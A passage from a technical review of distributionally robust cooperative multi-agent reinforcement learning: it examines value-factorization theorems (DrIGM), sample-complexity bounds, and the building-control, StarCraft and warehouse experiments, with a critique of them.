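| Agent 1, action 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2, action 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
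| Agent 2, action 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If each agent chooses by the last column, agent 1 takes action 2 and agent 2 takes action 1, so the cautious agents make the same choice as the team that ignored P2.

Adding the agents' separate worst cases can undervalue a joint action, because those worst cases may come from different models and so cannot occur together. For (1,1), agent 1's lower value is 0, under P1, and agent 2's is 0.5, under P2. They add up to 0.5, although (1,1) is worth 0.7 under either model. For (2,1), both lower values come from P2, so their sum of 0.6 is correct. Separate caution therefore undervalues the safe joint action, (1,1), by 0.2 but values the risky one, (2,1), correctly.

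The outcome also depends on arbitrary constants in the individual values. These values are only utilities, so we can add a constant to all of one agent's values under P2 and subtract it from the other's without changing any team value. If agent 1 gains 0.3 and agent 2 loses 0.3, the cautious agents choose (2,2). If the shift goes the other way, they choose (1,1). Both choices are robust, and only shifts of less than 0.1 in either direction produce the error. A member of a team has no reward of its own, so its individual worst case is not well defined.

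Under P1, agent 1 does better with action 2 and agent 2 does better with action 1, whatever the other does. Under P2, both preferences are reversed, but again neither depends on the other agent's action. In the column of lower values, agent 1 does better with action 1 if agent 2 takes action 1 (0.7 against 0.6), and with action 2 if agent 2 takes action 2 (0.7 against 0.4). Guarding against both models therefore creates a coordination problem, because the agents now have to match their actions, which neither model alone requires.

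### The robust principle and its three theorems

Qu and colleagues respond by extending individual-global-max (IGM), the requirement that the agents' separate best actions together form a best joint action, to distributionally robust IGM (DrIGM). Let Q_rob(h, a) be the team's robust value after joint history h and joint action a. The agents' values satisfy DrIGM if the joint action maximizes Q_rob whenever each agent takes an action that maximizes its own robust value. With only one model in the set, DrIGM is the same as IGM.

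Theorem 1 shows how to construct such values for a rectangular set, in which the adversary chooses separately after each joint history and joint action. The construction starts with a joint action ā that has the highest robust value and a model in the set under which ā is worth the least. Every agent then uses its individual values from that model. By the theorem, these values satisfy DrIGM if every model in the set has individual values that satisfy the ordinary principle.

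By Theorem 2, DrIGM holds if the values under every model have the form that VDN, QMIX or QTRAN requires. QTRAN, a 2019 method, learns a separate joint value, which need not rise with each agent's own value. Theorem 3 is the lower bound from the previous section. If the deployment model is in the set, the robust values do not exceed the best values achievable under that model.

The central idea is sound, because a team needs all its agents to prepare for the same model. But Theorem 1 fails as stated, and the paper's example shows why.

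### Testing the first theorem

In the example, ā can be (1,1) or (2,2). Both are worth 0.7 under P1 and under P2, so the construction allows either model. If the agents use their values from P1, they choose (2,1), the joint action the theorem was meant to avoid. If they use their values from P2, they choose (1,2), whose worst case is only 0.4.

The theorem requires a rectangular set, and the example's set is not rectangular, but making it rectangular does not help. The enlarged set also contains the models that follow P1 after one joint action and P2 after the other. The value of (1,1) is still 0.7 under every model in the enlarged set, so the construction still allows the agents to use P1.

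The failure is easy to see when P1 and P2 tie exactly, but its cause is more general. In a rectangular set, what happens after ā does not restrict what happens after the other joint actions, so a model can be the worst for ā and still make a dangerous alternative look excellent. The proof requires the joint actions that are best under the chosen model to also be best when each is judged by its own worst model. This does not hold, because (2,1) is the best joint action under P1 but has its worst case under P2.

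When Qu and colleagues apply the theorem to the example, they get the right answer by departing from their definition. They take agent 1's values from P2 (0.2 and 0.1) and agent 2's values from P1 (0.7 and 0.4), which leads to (1,1). Swapping the models leads to (2,2). In both cases the agents rely on different models, which the theorem was supposed to prevent. With their choice of models, the individual values for (1,1) add up to 0.9, more than the 0.7 it earns under either model.

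Requiring the agents to use a model that is worst for every joint action at once repairs the theorem. A rectangular set contains such a model whenever the minimum in the robust Bellman equation is attained, as it is for the contamination and total variation sets.

We can find the worst-case model, P*, by solving the robust Bellman equation and recording which next-state distribution gives the minimum for each joint history and joint action. Rectangularity lets us combine these distributions into a single model. Each minimum is then the average under P*, so the robust values satisfy the ordinary Bellman equation for P*. That equation has only one solution, so the best achievable values under P* equal the robust values everywhere. If the agents' individual values satisfy the ordinary IGM principle under P*, they also satisfy DrIGM.

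In the example, P* follows P1 after (1,2) and P2 after (2,1), which gives values of 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. P* is not in the original set of two models. As Qu and colleagues suggest in a remark, the repaired theorem also needs individual values only for P*, not for every model in the set.

### Whether the worst model can be factored

After the repair, the difficulty is in Theorem 2, because the values under P* may not have the form that the learning methods need. Qu and colleagues do not check whether they have it in their example, but the calculation is short.

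VDN cannot represent the table, because an additive factorization requires the values of (1,1) and (2,2) to have the same sum as those of (1,2) and (2,1), and the sums are 1.4 and 1.0. QMIX cannot represent it either, because it requires each agent to rank its actions in the same order whatever the other agent does. If agent 1 ranks action 1 at least as high as action 2, then (1,2) must be worth at least as much as (2,2), but 0.4 is less than 0.7. If it ranks action 2 at least as high as action 1, then (2,1) must be worth at least as much as (1,1), but 0.6 is less than 0.7.

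P1 and P2 are both additive, but every rectangular set that contains them also contains a model that is neither additive nor monotone. Theorem 2 assumes that all models in the set have the required form, which is a much stronger assumption than it appears. Apart from trivial cases, no contamination or total variation set with a positive radius satisfies it for VDN, because the adversary can always change what follows only one joint action, which breaks the equality of the two sums. For QMIX, the required form still holds after small changes as long as they do not reverse any agent's preference.

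The problem affects decisions as well as values. Suppose VDN trains on the correct robust values with equal amounts of data on all four joint actions. The closest additive table assigns 0.6 to (1,1), 0.5 to (1,2), 0.7 to (2,1) and 0.6 to (2,2), so the agents choose (2,1) again. The closest monotone table assigns 0.67 to every joint action except (1,2), which stays at 0.4. To represent that difference, agent 1 must prefer action 2 and agent 2 must prefer action 1, so QMIX also chooses (2,1). In real training, most of the data come from the joint action the team currently prefers, so a team that has settled on (1,1) might stay there.

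QTRAN comes closer. It can meet its own condition here only by leaving each agent indifferent between its two actions, because (1,1) and (2,2) tie. If (2,2) were worth 0.69, QTRAN could meet the condition by having both agents slightly prefer action 1.

#### Sets that create the problem and sets that do not

The shape of the uncertainty set determines whether guarding against model error creates a need to match actions. A contamination set around P1 needs a radius of 2/3 to include P2. With that radius, the adversary can send the team to the state worth 0.4 with probability 2/3 after any joint action. The robust values are then 0.5 for (1,1) and (2,2), 0.4 for (1,2) and 0.6 for (2,1). These values are still additive, and the team still chooses (2,1).

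This follows from the earlier finding that contamination is equivalent to a lower discount factor. Contamination reduces all four values towards the same minimum and leaves their order unchanged. Because P1 is deterministic here, a total variation set of the same radius around it is identical to the contamination set. So neither of the two kinds of set that Qu and colleagues use would solve their example with P1 as the nominal model. Both treat (1,1) as just as uncertain as (2,1), but the engineers in the example know that (1,1) is safe.

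With P2 as the nominal model, the two kinds of set lead to different joint actions. A total variation set with a radius of 2/3, which includes P1, gives robust values of 0.5 for (1,1) and (2,2) and 0.4 for the others, so the agents should match their actions even though the nominal model is additive. A contamination set around P2 would keep the nominal choice of (1,2) at any radius below 1.

A second example by Qu and colleagues shows that the worst model can be easier to factor than the nominal one. The nominal values are the non-additive ones from the first section (0.7, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.5), while under the worst model all four joint actions are worth 0.4. Any individual values then satisfy DrIGM. But the agents have no reason to prefer one action over another, and if the nominal model is true, they may earn 0.4 when 1.0 was available.

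#### What one agent can know

Theorem 1 covers one joint history at a time. At a single joint history, the agents' values can always meet the ordinary principle, because each agent can favour its part of the best joint action. Finding values that work at every joint history is hard when each agent knows only its own history.

The robots that lift a beam cannot do this on a slippery floor. Robot 1 should lift only if its partner has also arrived, but its own history is the same whether or not the partner has. No function of that history and its action can therefore identify the right choice in both cases. The principle holds in the nominal model, where both robots always arrive, but fails in the models with slipping, which are the reason for robust training.

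Qu and colleagues assume that the agents' observations together reveal the full state, but a robot that sees only part of them may still not know the state. The assumption also affects the guarantee, because the robust values describe what the team could earn if it acted on its joint history, as a central controller would. With a slip probability of 0.05 and no waiting, the central controller earned 5.99 and the separate robots earned 2.49. A lower bound on what the central controller earns may therefore not hold for the separate robots.

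### Training towards the worst case

The learning algorithm never constructs P*. It changes only the number towards which ordinary value factorization adjusts the team's value. Qu and colleagues combine two kinds of uncertainty set with three kinds of factorization, which gives six algorithms. At every training step, each algorithm does the following:

1. The agents act in the nominal environment, usually taking the actions that they value most and sometimes random ones. The program stores what happened.
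2. It draws a batch of stored steps. Each contains a joint history h, a joint action a, a reward r and the next joint history.
3. For each step, every agent finds its best action at its own next history. The factorization combines the values of these actions into one team value, Q′. A slowly updated copy of the networks supplies these values, which keeps the learning stable.
4. The program computes a robust target y from r and Q′.
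5. It adjusts the networks to reduce the squared difference between Q_tot(h, a) and y.

The third step relies on DrIGM to find the best next joint action, which the robust Bellman equation needs. If DrIGM fails, the target may use the wrong joint action.

For a contamination set with radius ρ, the target is

y = r + γ(1 − ρ)Q′.

For total variation it is

y = r + γ[min(Q′, η) − ρη].

An adversary with a total variation budget takes probability away from the best next states first. The formula has the same effect on average, by capping every outcome at η and subtracting the constant ρη.

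The example from the previous section shows that this works. The next states are worth 10, 6 and 0, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and ρ is 0.1. The best cap is η = 10.

| Next state worth | Ordinary target | Contamination target | Total variation target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.10 | 9.1 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 5.86 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| Average | 7.66 | 6.99 | 6.76 |

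The Bellman equations give the averages. The program can compute them using only samples from the nominal model, even though they describe the worst models in the set.

The best cap depends on the full state and the joint action, so another network learns it as a function η(s, a). Training adjusts this network to maximize the average of the bracket. This maximum equals the true worst case, so an inaccurate cap makes the average target too low but never too high. The team needs the network only during training.

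Both formulas assume that the worst state has a value of zero. For total variation, Qu and colleagues also restrict η to zero or more, which makes sense if returns are never negative. In the building, all returns are negative. Under this restriction, the best cap is η = 0, and the target becomes the ordinary target, r + γQ′, with no robustness. The loss that trains the η network does not include the restriction, so the learned cap can fall below zero and still rank the joint actions correctly.

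### How many samples a robust equilibrium takes

Qu and colleagues do not say how much data their algorithms need. Researchers have studied that question mainly for robust Markov games, asking how many samples from the nominal model are enough to find an approximate equilibrium. Most of their results assume a simulator that can start from any state and joint action.

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. S is the number of states and H is the number of steps. ε is the most any agent could still improve its worst case by deviating. A_i is the number of actions agent i has, and A_max is the largest A_i. D is the smaller of H and one divided by the smallest radius.

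| Result | Uncertainty set | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Separate for each joint action | S H³ D (A_1 × … × A_n) / ε² |
| Gai and Shi | Around an average over the other agents' actions | H⁹ d³ / ε⁴ |
| Wang | Separate for each joint action | S A_max H⁵ D⁴ / ε⁴ |

Shi and colleagues sample every joint action in every state, estimate the nominal model and work backwards from the last step. For ten zones with five heating levels each, the product in the first row is 9,765,625. They also prove that every algorithm needs at least as many samples as the same formula gives with A_max, here 5, in place of the product. In this example, their two bounds therefore differ by a factor of almost two million.

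Their robust bound is never larger than the corresponding bound for games without an uncertainty set, which has H in place of D, because D is never larger than H. Over the 288 steps of a day in the building, a radius of 0.1 makes the robust bound about 29 times smaller. A strong adversary limits how much the distant future can matter, so the program has less to estimate.

*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) avoids the product by changing the uncertainty set. The method averages the next-state distribution over the other agents' likely actions, then centers agent i's set on that average. It also handles very large or infinite state spaces by describing each state and individual action with d features. If the features just list every state and action, d equals S × A_max, so the bound no longer grows exponentially with the number of agents. Because the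 bound includes H to the ninth power, it is useful for showing growth rates but not for estimating how much data is needed in practice.

The new set describes a different kind of uncertainty, as an example by Wang shows. Two equally likely joint actions lead to states worth 0 and 1, and the total variation radius is 0.5. An adversary that acts after each joint action cannot lower the first value but can lower the second to 0.5, for an average of 0.25. An adversary that acts on the averaged distribution can move all the probability from the good state to the bad one, which lowers the average to 0. The new set also depends on the agents' policies, so it changes whenever they learn. Engineers who measured how far their simulator is from a real building could not use that measurement directly as the set's radius.

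In November 2026, Wang removed the product while keeping the original uncertainty set. The algorithm works backwards through the steps, and at each state the agents play many practice rounds. Each round, every agent draws an action from its current mixture, and the simulator returns a batch of next states for the joint action. Each agent computes its own worst-case value from this shared batch and adjusts only the weight of the action it took. The algorithm needs a batch because a worst-case average is not a simple average of samples, so its estimate is biased. Without an uncertainty set, one next state per round would be enough. The bias shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size and does not depend on the number of states. The number of rounds and the batch size both grow as 1/ε², which explains the fourth power in the table.

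Apart from constants and logarithms, this bound is lower than that of Shi and colleagues only if the product of the action counts, divided by A_max, exceeds H²D³/ε². For the building with a radius of 0.1 and ε = 1, the threshold is about 83 million. With ten zones, the quotient is about 2 million, so the older bound is lower. The newer bound becomes lower at thirteen zones, or at sixteen if ε is 0.1.

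Without a simulator, learning can be impossible. Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, study agents that learn only by acting in the nominal environment. They construct a game in which the worst model leads to states that the nominal one never reaches. Under any algorithm, the agents' total shortfall from a robust equilibrium in that game grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so they never learn to play well. Robots that never slip in training face the same obstacle, because they cannot learn what to do after a slip. Even in a game without this obstacle, Farhat and colleagues find that the unavoidable shortfall grows with the square root of the number of joint actions.

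#### An equilibrium can be a poor result for a team

The savings in the table's last two rows apply to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a weak kind of equilibrium. In it, a device draws a joint action at each step and sends each agent its part, and no agent can improve its worst case by deciding in advance to ignore the device. Using such a policy requires a shared source of randomness at deployment, which agents in centralized training with decentralized execution do not normally have.

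More importantly, an equilibrium only guarantees that no agent can improve the result by changing its action alone, and several agents might still improve it together. Suppose the ten zones share a reward of 1 for one of their 9,765,625 joint actions and nothing for any other. If at least two zones have the wrong setting, no zone can improve the result alone, so almost every joint action is an equilibrium with zero reward. Such an equilibrium can be found with little data, but it may take millions of tries to find the rewarded joint action.

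For a single agent, Shi and colleagues' upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed match, and both grow in proportion to the number of actions. A team that shares a reward and sees the full state is equivalent to a single agent whose actions are the joint actions. In the hardest cases, the number of samples needed to find the best robust team policy must therefore grow with the product of the agents' numbers of actions. A team can need fewer samples only if its task has some structure, such as values that actually factor.

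All the sample bounds also assume that every agent sees the current state. For agents that act on separate histories, like those in the building, there is no bound yet on how much data the team needs to come close to its best robust joint policy.

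## Experiments with teams trained against an uncertainty set

No theorem shows how much robust training helps agents that act on separate histories, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Two studies trained both ordinary and robust teams and reported scores for each. Qu and colleagues used the heated building and a StarCraft battle, and Liu and colleagues used two simulations of an Amazon sorting warehouse.

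### Training in Tucson and testing in New York

For the building, Qu and colleagues trained VDN, QMIX and QTRAN teams without an uncertainty set, with a total variation set, and with a contamination set, with five independent runs of each. Every team trained for 600 simulated days, drawn from days 1 to 200 of Tucson's weather, and every test covered 50 days.

Returns in the building are negative, so the reported score is (return + 9,000)/9,000. A score of 1 would mean perfect comfort with no energy use, and a difference of 0.01 equals 90 points of return a day. In one test, the teams stayed in Tucson but faced days 400 to 600, which Qu and colleagues call a seasonal shift. In the other, they faced the same days in New York. The table compares ordinary teams with teams trained against the total variation set.

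| Test | Method | Ordinary team | Robust team | Gap | Standard error of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucson, new season | VDN | 0.877 ± 0.012 | 0.898 ± 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Tucson, new season | QMIX | 0.895 ± 0.008 | 0.916 ± 0.006 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Tucson, new season | QTRAN | 0.816 ± 0.036 | 0.861 ± 0.006 | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| New York, new season | VDN | 0.440 ± 0.040 | 0.627 ± 0.049 | 0.187 | 0.063 |
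| New York, new season | QMIX | 0.478 ± 0.052 | 0.520 ± 0.048 | 0.042 | 0.071 |
| New York, new season | QTRAN | 0.654 ± 0.066 | 0.733 ± 0.026 | 0.079 | 0.071 |

The number after each ± is the standard error, which estimates how much the average of five runs would typically change if someone repeated all five. The last column combines the two errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

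The robust teams have the higher average in all six rows, and the gap exceeds its standard error in every row except QMIX in New York. With five runs on each side, however, a gap must be about 2.3 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level, and only VDN's gain in New York, at 3.0 times, is that large. The two tests also used the same training conditions, so the same teams may have produced both sets of scores.

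Robust training improved the QTRAN runs' average performance and made their results more consistent. In the Tucson test, the standard error across five runs fell from 0.036 to 0.006. This consistency matters to an owner who will install only one trained team.

Training against contamination sets improved scores less than training against total variation sets. In New York it raised the score by 0.111 with VDN, 0.022 with QMIX and 0.028 with QTRAN, but in Tucson it lowered the VDN team's score by 0.008. None of these differences is significant. The abstract of the conference version, *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Value Factorization*, describes the improvement as consistent, which is true of the averages for total variation but not for contamination.

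Qu and colleagues reported a gain in New York of 10 to 40%, but that percentage depends on the 9,000 points they added to every return. Total variation training reduced the daily penalty by 33% with VDN, 23% with QTRAN and 8% with QMIX.

#### Extra information for the robust teams

Qu and colleagues also tested the teams in six cities on days 1 to 200. They report that the robust teams consistently beat the ordinary ones and that scores fell further in cities less like Tucson. The researchers had chosen the radius based on its results in Tampa and Honolulu, so those two cities are not independent tests.

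That choice also gave the robust teams information from two more climates, Tampa and Honolulu, while the ordinary teams had no setting tuned this way. Contamination is equivalent to a lower discount factor, so an ordinary team with its discount factor tuned on those two climates would be the same as the contamination team. Total variation sets have no such simple equivalent. They scored higher than contamination in all six comparisons, but the errors could explain most of the differences.

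A third kind of team had more information than the other two because it trained in five cities, including Seattle but not New York. Qu and colleagues adapted its training method from one that Liu and colleagues developed for the warehouse. The method trains teams on several known environments and guards against the one with the worst reward. With VDN, this group-based method scored 0.624 ± 0.056 in New York, practically the same as the 0.627 of the robust team trained only in Tucson. With QMIX and QTRAN, it scored below even the ordinary teams.

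The group-based VDN team also scored 0.624 in Tucson, where the ordinary team reached 0.877. Its score therefore changed little after the move partly because it did poorly in both cities. One likely reason is that a new climate mostly changes which temperatures come next and hardly changes the reward for given temperatures and settings. Training against the worst reward then has little to protect against. The experiments did not include an ordinary team trained on the same five cities, which would help separate the benefit of varied weather from the effect of preparing for the worst.

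#### How much regret remained in New York

No team in these experiments trained on New York's weather, so the deployment regret is unknown. The robust QTRAN team had the best score there, 0.733, and the best policy for New York must do at least as well. Apart from sampling error, a team's regret is therefore at least the difference between 0.733 and its own score. That difference is 0.293, or about 2,600 points a day, for the ordinary VDN team and 0.106, or about 950 points a day, for the robust VDN team.

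The choice of factorization method mattered about as much as robust training. In New York, an ordinary QTRAN team did better on average than a robust VDN or QMIX team. In Tucson it was the worst of the three ordinary teams, so an engineer with only the Tucson results would probably have rejected the method that performed best in New York.

### The simulated weather and its rewards

"Days 400 to 600" raises a question about both tests, because SustainGym's building simulator reads its weather from a file that covers only one year. A user picks the starting day with a number called a seed. In the published code, any seed above 365 starts the episode at the last five minutes of the year, and the file then starts over.

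If Qu and colleagues used day numbers as seeds, all 50 test episodes covered the same day, 1 January. If they kept counting into a second pass through the file, the tests covered days 35 to 235, most of which also belong to the training period. They do not explain how they arranged the weather, and may have done it some other way. The seasonal test could contain much less new weather than its name suggests, and the New York scores could come from a single winter day.

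This also affects whether the test models fall inside the uncertainty sets. If the Tucson test reused training days, its model was the nominal model, which every set contains. The New York model is almost certainly outside them, as explained earlier, so the robustness guarantee cannot account for the gain there.

The robust training targets also assume that the worst possible state is worth zero, but the SustainGym code computes each reward as the negative sum of an energy penalty and a comfort penalty. Qu and colleagues describe adding 9,000 only to the returns they report, and their pseudocode stores each reward unchanged. If training followed that description, the teams trained on negative rewards, so the values they learned are not guaranteed minimums.

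A simple remedy would have been to add 31.25 points to each reward before training, which is 9,000 points spread evenly over 288 steps. This would have kept rewards from falling below zero, provided that no single reward is below −31.25.

### Noisy enemy positions in StarCraft

Qu and colleagues ran their other test on a StarCraft map where three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which have to get close to attack. The agents trained with accurate observations, but in the tests, the enemy positions each agent observed had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.75. The benchmark divides positions by an agent's sight range, so a typical error was three quarters of the distance an agent can see.

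The researchers trained VDN and QMIX teams against contamination sets, with five runs for each radius. They left out QTRAN because it is known to do badly on this benchmark. *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Representations* (Yeh, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, presents the same results and labels the radii 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. At small radii, the robust teams won significantly more often than the ordinary ones. As the radius grew, the gain rose and then fell.

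Qu and colleagues see this as support for their theory, since a small radius prepares the team for the shift and a large one makes it too cautious. But the theory guarantees a minimum return only when the set contains the deployment model, which is a reason to choose a radius at least as large as the shift. Tuning a discount factor would also be expected to produce a rise followed by a fall. If the ordinary team used the common discount factor of 0.99, its effective horizon was 100 steps. A radius of 0.02 would shorten that to 34 steps, and a radius of 0.10 to 9. A moderate reduction may well help when observations are poor, but a severe one would leave the team unable to plan a retreat.

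The sweep also compared the five radii under the test condition, so the best one will tend to look better than it is, because some of its lead is due to luck. In the building experiment, Qu and colleagues avoided this problem for New York by choosing the radius elsewhere. A second noise level could have served the same purpose here.

The noise does not change how the battle unfolds, so it leaves the transition model unchanged. Qu and colleagues define their sets over histories, which include observations, so noise does count as a change in that sense, but it still falls outside the sets. In a nearly deterministic game, a joint action leads to one exact set of observations, which continuous noise will almost never reproduce. The total variation distance between the distributions with and without noise is then close to 1, ten times the largest radius in the sweep.

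This experiment is weak evidence about teams that face changed dynamics, because Li and colleagues found that robustness to one kind of disturbance does not generalize to other kinds. StarCraft also has a weakness as a test of noisy vision. Ellis and colleagues showed that teams can win some of its battles without seeing anything, and errors in enemy positions do not affect a team that ignores those positions.

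### Nine demand patterns in a small warehouse

In the warehouse, mobile robots carry packages to chutes, and each chute serves one destination at a time. Packages without a suitable chute recirculate through the system. Each destination has one agent, which assigns a value to requesting another chute and a value to not requesting one. A central program then picks the combination of requests with the highest total value that the available chutes allow.

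The smaller of the two simulations by Liu and colleagues has 20 destinations and 10 chutes. An episode has ten half-hour steps, and 1,200 packages arrive at each step. Nine demand patterns determine the packages' destinations. Each is a bell curve over the numbered destinations, and the curves differ only in their centres. At one extreme, 73% of the packages go to destination 1 and 21% to destination 2. At the other, destinations 4 and 5 are the busiest, with 20% each.

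Training against the worst pattern starts with a separate network that learns to predict the reward under each of the nine patterns, given a state and a joint action. During the team's training, the agents choose a joint action, and the simulator runs the step with the pattern that has the lowest predicted reward. The team then learns from the result. Liu and colleagues compared this method with several alternatives, all trained for the nine patterns and tested on new packages drawn from them.

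| Training | Recirculation rate | Packages recirculated, of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on all nine patterns | 2.16% ± 2.35% | 259 |
| Pattern drawn at random at every step | 1.56% ± 1.45% | 187 |
| Worst pattern, as predicted | 0.56% ± 0.18% | 68 |
| Worst pattern, found by trying all nine | 0.55% ± 0.13% | 66 |
| A separate team for each pattern | 0.53% ± 0.14% | 63 |

The last row gives an estimate of regret, which the building experiment lacks. The ordinary team recirculated 196 more packages than teams trained separately for each pattern, and the robust team recirculated 4 more. The separate teams are learned policies and may not be the best possible, so both figures could understate the true regret.

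Predicting the worst pattern worked about as well as checking all nine, and it cut training time from at least 2,900 seconds to under 300. Drawing a pattern at random produced more than a third of the improvement over ordinary training, so some of the gain may come from mixing patterns within an episode. Liu and colleagues do not report how the results varied between training runs, so the size of each contribution is uncertain.

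#### Patterns that do not conflict

Robustness reduced performance very little in this simulation, and the demand patterns may explain why. A package recirculates only if its destination has no chute. If the first ten destinations each had one chute throughout, only 0.14% of packages would go to a destination without a chute under the most spread-out pattern, and a smaller share would under the other eight.

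One plan therefore suits all nine patterns almost perfectly, and a team does not have to sacrifice performance under one pattern to do well under another. The ordinary team was trained for a good average over the patterns, which also favours this plan. So the ordinary team did worse because it learned less well, and worst-case training appears to have improved learning. This is probably because a missing chute for destination 8 barely reduces performance when most packages go to destination 1, while training on the worst pattern concentrates on the cases where that chute matters.

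Conflicting patterns would be a harder test. For example, one pattern might spread packages evenly over destinations 1 to 10 and another over destinations 11 to 20. A separate team for each pattern could send every package to a chute. A team prepared for both would leave at least half the packages without a chute under one of them, because the agents in this simulation observe only the numbers of chutes and cannot tell which pattern they face.

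### One year of data against four

The larger simulation has 187 chutes, 120 destinations and 21 demand patterns from four years of records. Each simulated day lasts 11 hours and is divided into five-minute steps. The robust team's recirculation rate was on average 80% lower than the ordinary team's across the demand patterns.

This figure is less informative than the smaller experiment, because the two teams trained on different data. The robust team trained on all 21 demand patterns, while the ordinary team trained only on the five from Year 4, so the other 16 were new only to the ordinary team. Averaging the detailed results by year shows how much this difference matters.

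| Year of the test pattern | Number of patterns | Reduction in recirculation rate | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 94% | +27% |
| 2 | 6 | 87% | +5% |
| 3 | 5 | 84% | +7% |
| 4 | 5 | 62% | +3% |

The robust team's advantage was smallest in the year on which both teams had trained, so some of the 80% must come from its additional data. The comparison cannot show how much, but adding an ordinary team trained on all 21 patterns would. The smaller simulation includes that kind of team, so it isolates the effect of worst-case training better, even though it is far less realistic.

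Some of the published averages also disagree with the detailed results. Liu and colleagues report an average reduction of 33.64% in the number of recirculated packages, but the smallest reduction for any individual pattern is 36.71%, so no average could be as low as 33.64%. The simple average of these reductions is about 82%. For throughput, the published average increase is 5.62%, but the simple average is 10.2%. The published figure of 80% for the recirculation rate is close to its simple average of 82%.

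Separate teams for each pattern lowered the recirculation rate by 85%, to about 15% of the ordinary team's rate. The robust team's rate was about 20% of the ordinary team's, so it recirculated over a third more than the separate teams did, a shortfall that Liu and colleagues call marginal. In the smaller simulation the difference was about 7%. The larger difference here would fit the idea that real demand patterns conflict more than the nine bell curves do.

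All the tests in this comparison used new samples from the patterns in the robust team's training data. Liu and colleagues also tested demand outside the uncertainty set and report that performance stayed consistent. They kept the daily number of packages constant in every case, so the results cover changes in where packages go but not changes in volume, such as a Christmas rush that doubles the number of packages.

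For the large warehouse, checking every pattern at every step would have taken about 924 hours on a machine with 64 virtual processors, so the researchers needed the predictor. Demand there also changes the next state, because recirculated packages return to the queue. The researchers therefore applied the pattern chosen for its poor reward to the next state as well. The pattern that is worst now may not be the worst later, so the resulting value can be higher than the true worst case. They measured the difference at less than 0.57%.

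Neither simulation tests agents that must act alone. The central program resolves every conflict between the agents' requests before anything happens, so agents can't claim the same chute by misreading each other. The warehouse results show that worst-case training can prepare a centrally coordinated system for varied demand. Only the building and StarCraft experiments involve agents that act on separate histories.

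### The cost of robustness on the nominal model

Robust training is usually expected to lower reward when the nominal model turns out to be right. In the beam example, waiting two steps lowered the reward on a perfect floor from 10 to 9. Qu and colleagues argue that cooperative teams can avoid this loss. Their robust teams lost little or nothing in Tucson, and in several cases did better there than the ordinary teams. Qu and colleagues suggest that preparing for a wrong model also reduces errors that arise because agents see only part of the situation and act separately.

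By definition, no policy can do better on the nominal model than the optimal policy for that model. So if a robust team outperforms an ordinary team there, the ordinary team did not learn an optimal policy. The result is evidence about how well the two training methods learn, but it doesn't show how much performance on the nominal model a fully trained team would lose by being made robust.

The training settings suggest that the ordinary building teams had plenty of room to improve. Qu and colleagues refreshed the copy of the networks that supplies the training targets only every 25,000 steps. Training lasted 172,800 steps (600 days of 288 steps each), enough for six refreshes. Before the first refresh, the copy contained only arbitrary starting values, so the team learned to predict a single reward. Each refresh extended the prediction by one step. If the settings are as described, the final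 values reflect at most seven rewards, or 35 minutes, although the discount factor was meant to make the team plan a whole day ahead.

A team that looks ahead 35 minutes may still control temperatures quite well, but it is unlikely to be the best team for Tucson. Robust training could improve on it simply by making learning more stable. More stable learning would help a single agent too, and Qu and colleagues did not train a central controller to check whether the benefit depends on agents acting separately.

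The warehouse results were similar. The robust team recirculated fewer packages than the ordinary team under all five patterns in Year 4, even though the ordinary team had trained on that year. The reward penalises recirculation and the assignment of new chutes, so the ordinary team had probably not learned its own task as well as it could have. The robust team's throughput fell under two of the patterns, by 1.0% and 5.9%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training the team for robustness instead of throughput, but neither team's reward included throughput.

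Better tuning of ordinary teams could also narrow the gap. Li and colleagues substantially improved cooperation, robustness and resilience in every algorithm they tested by changing only the training settings. Early stopping and a higher learning rate for the network that estimates returns helped consistently. Some standard practices, such as having all agents share one network, could make teams less robust. Such tuning also improved methods designed for robustness, so it does not make those methods redundant. But a robust team with a tuned radius should be compared with an equally well-tuned ordinary team.

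For the building, that would mean refreshing the networks more often, trying several discount factors, and training until the score in Tucson stops rising. If robust teams still matched ordinary ones in Tucson, the claim that robustness does not lower a team's score would have much better support.

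## Other ways to prepare a team for changed conditions

Robust training prepares a team for the worst model in a chosen uncertainty set. Engineers can also train the team on many variants of the simulator, let the agents adapt after deployment, have them check on one another, make their policies less sensitive to small changes, or tune ordinary training more carefully. These approaches make different assumptions about the deployment model, and researchers have rarely compared them with robust training on the same cooperative task.

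### Training on many variants

Domain randomization changes the simulator's settings at random during training, so the team learns to do well on average over all variants. *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (2025) describes the usual version, in which every variant is equally likely. *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (Beerwerth, Alrifaee and colleagues, 2026) lists three things engineers vary: what the agents observe, physical properties such as mass and friction, and how quickly and strongly a machine responds to commands.

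The ranges can be narrow if the simulator is accurate. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drones trained with thrust varying by up to 10%, mass varying by up to 5%, and delays of up to 40 milliseconds, then flew on real hardware without further training. These drones raced one another, so the result provides little evidence about cooperation.

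The method assumes that the deployment model resembles the sampled variants and that good average performance matters more than a guaranteed minimum. The range of models considered can matter as much as whether the team optimizes for the average or the worst case. The table shows how many extra steps the two beam-lifting robots should wait under each criterion. Regret is how much worse a waiting time performs than the best one for the actual floor.

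| Criterion | Slip probability 0 to 0.05 | Slip probability 0 to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average return | 1 step | 2 steps |
| Smallest maximum regret | 1 step | 2 steps |
| Highest worst-case return | 2 steps | 3 steps |

Doubling the range makes the averaging team as cautious as a worst-case team trained on the original range.

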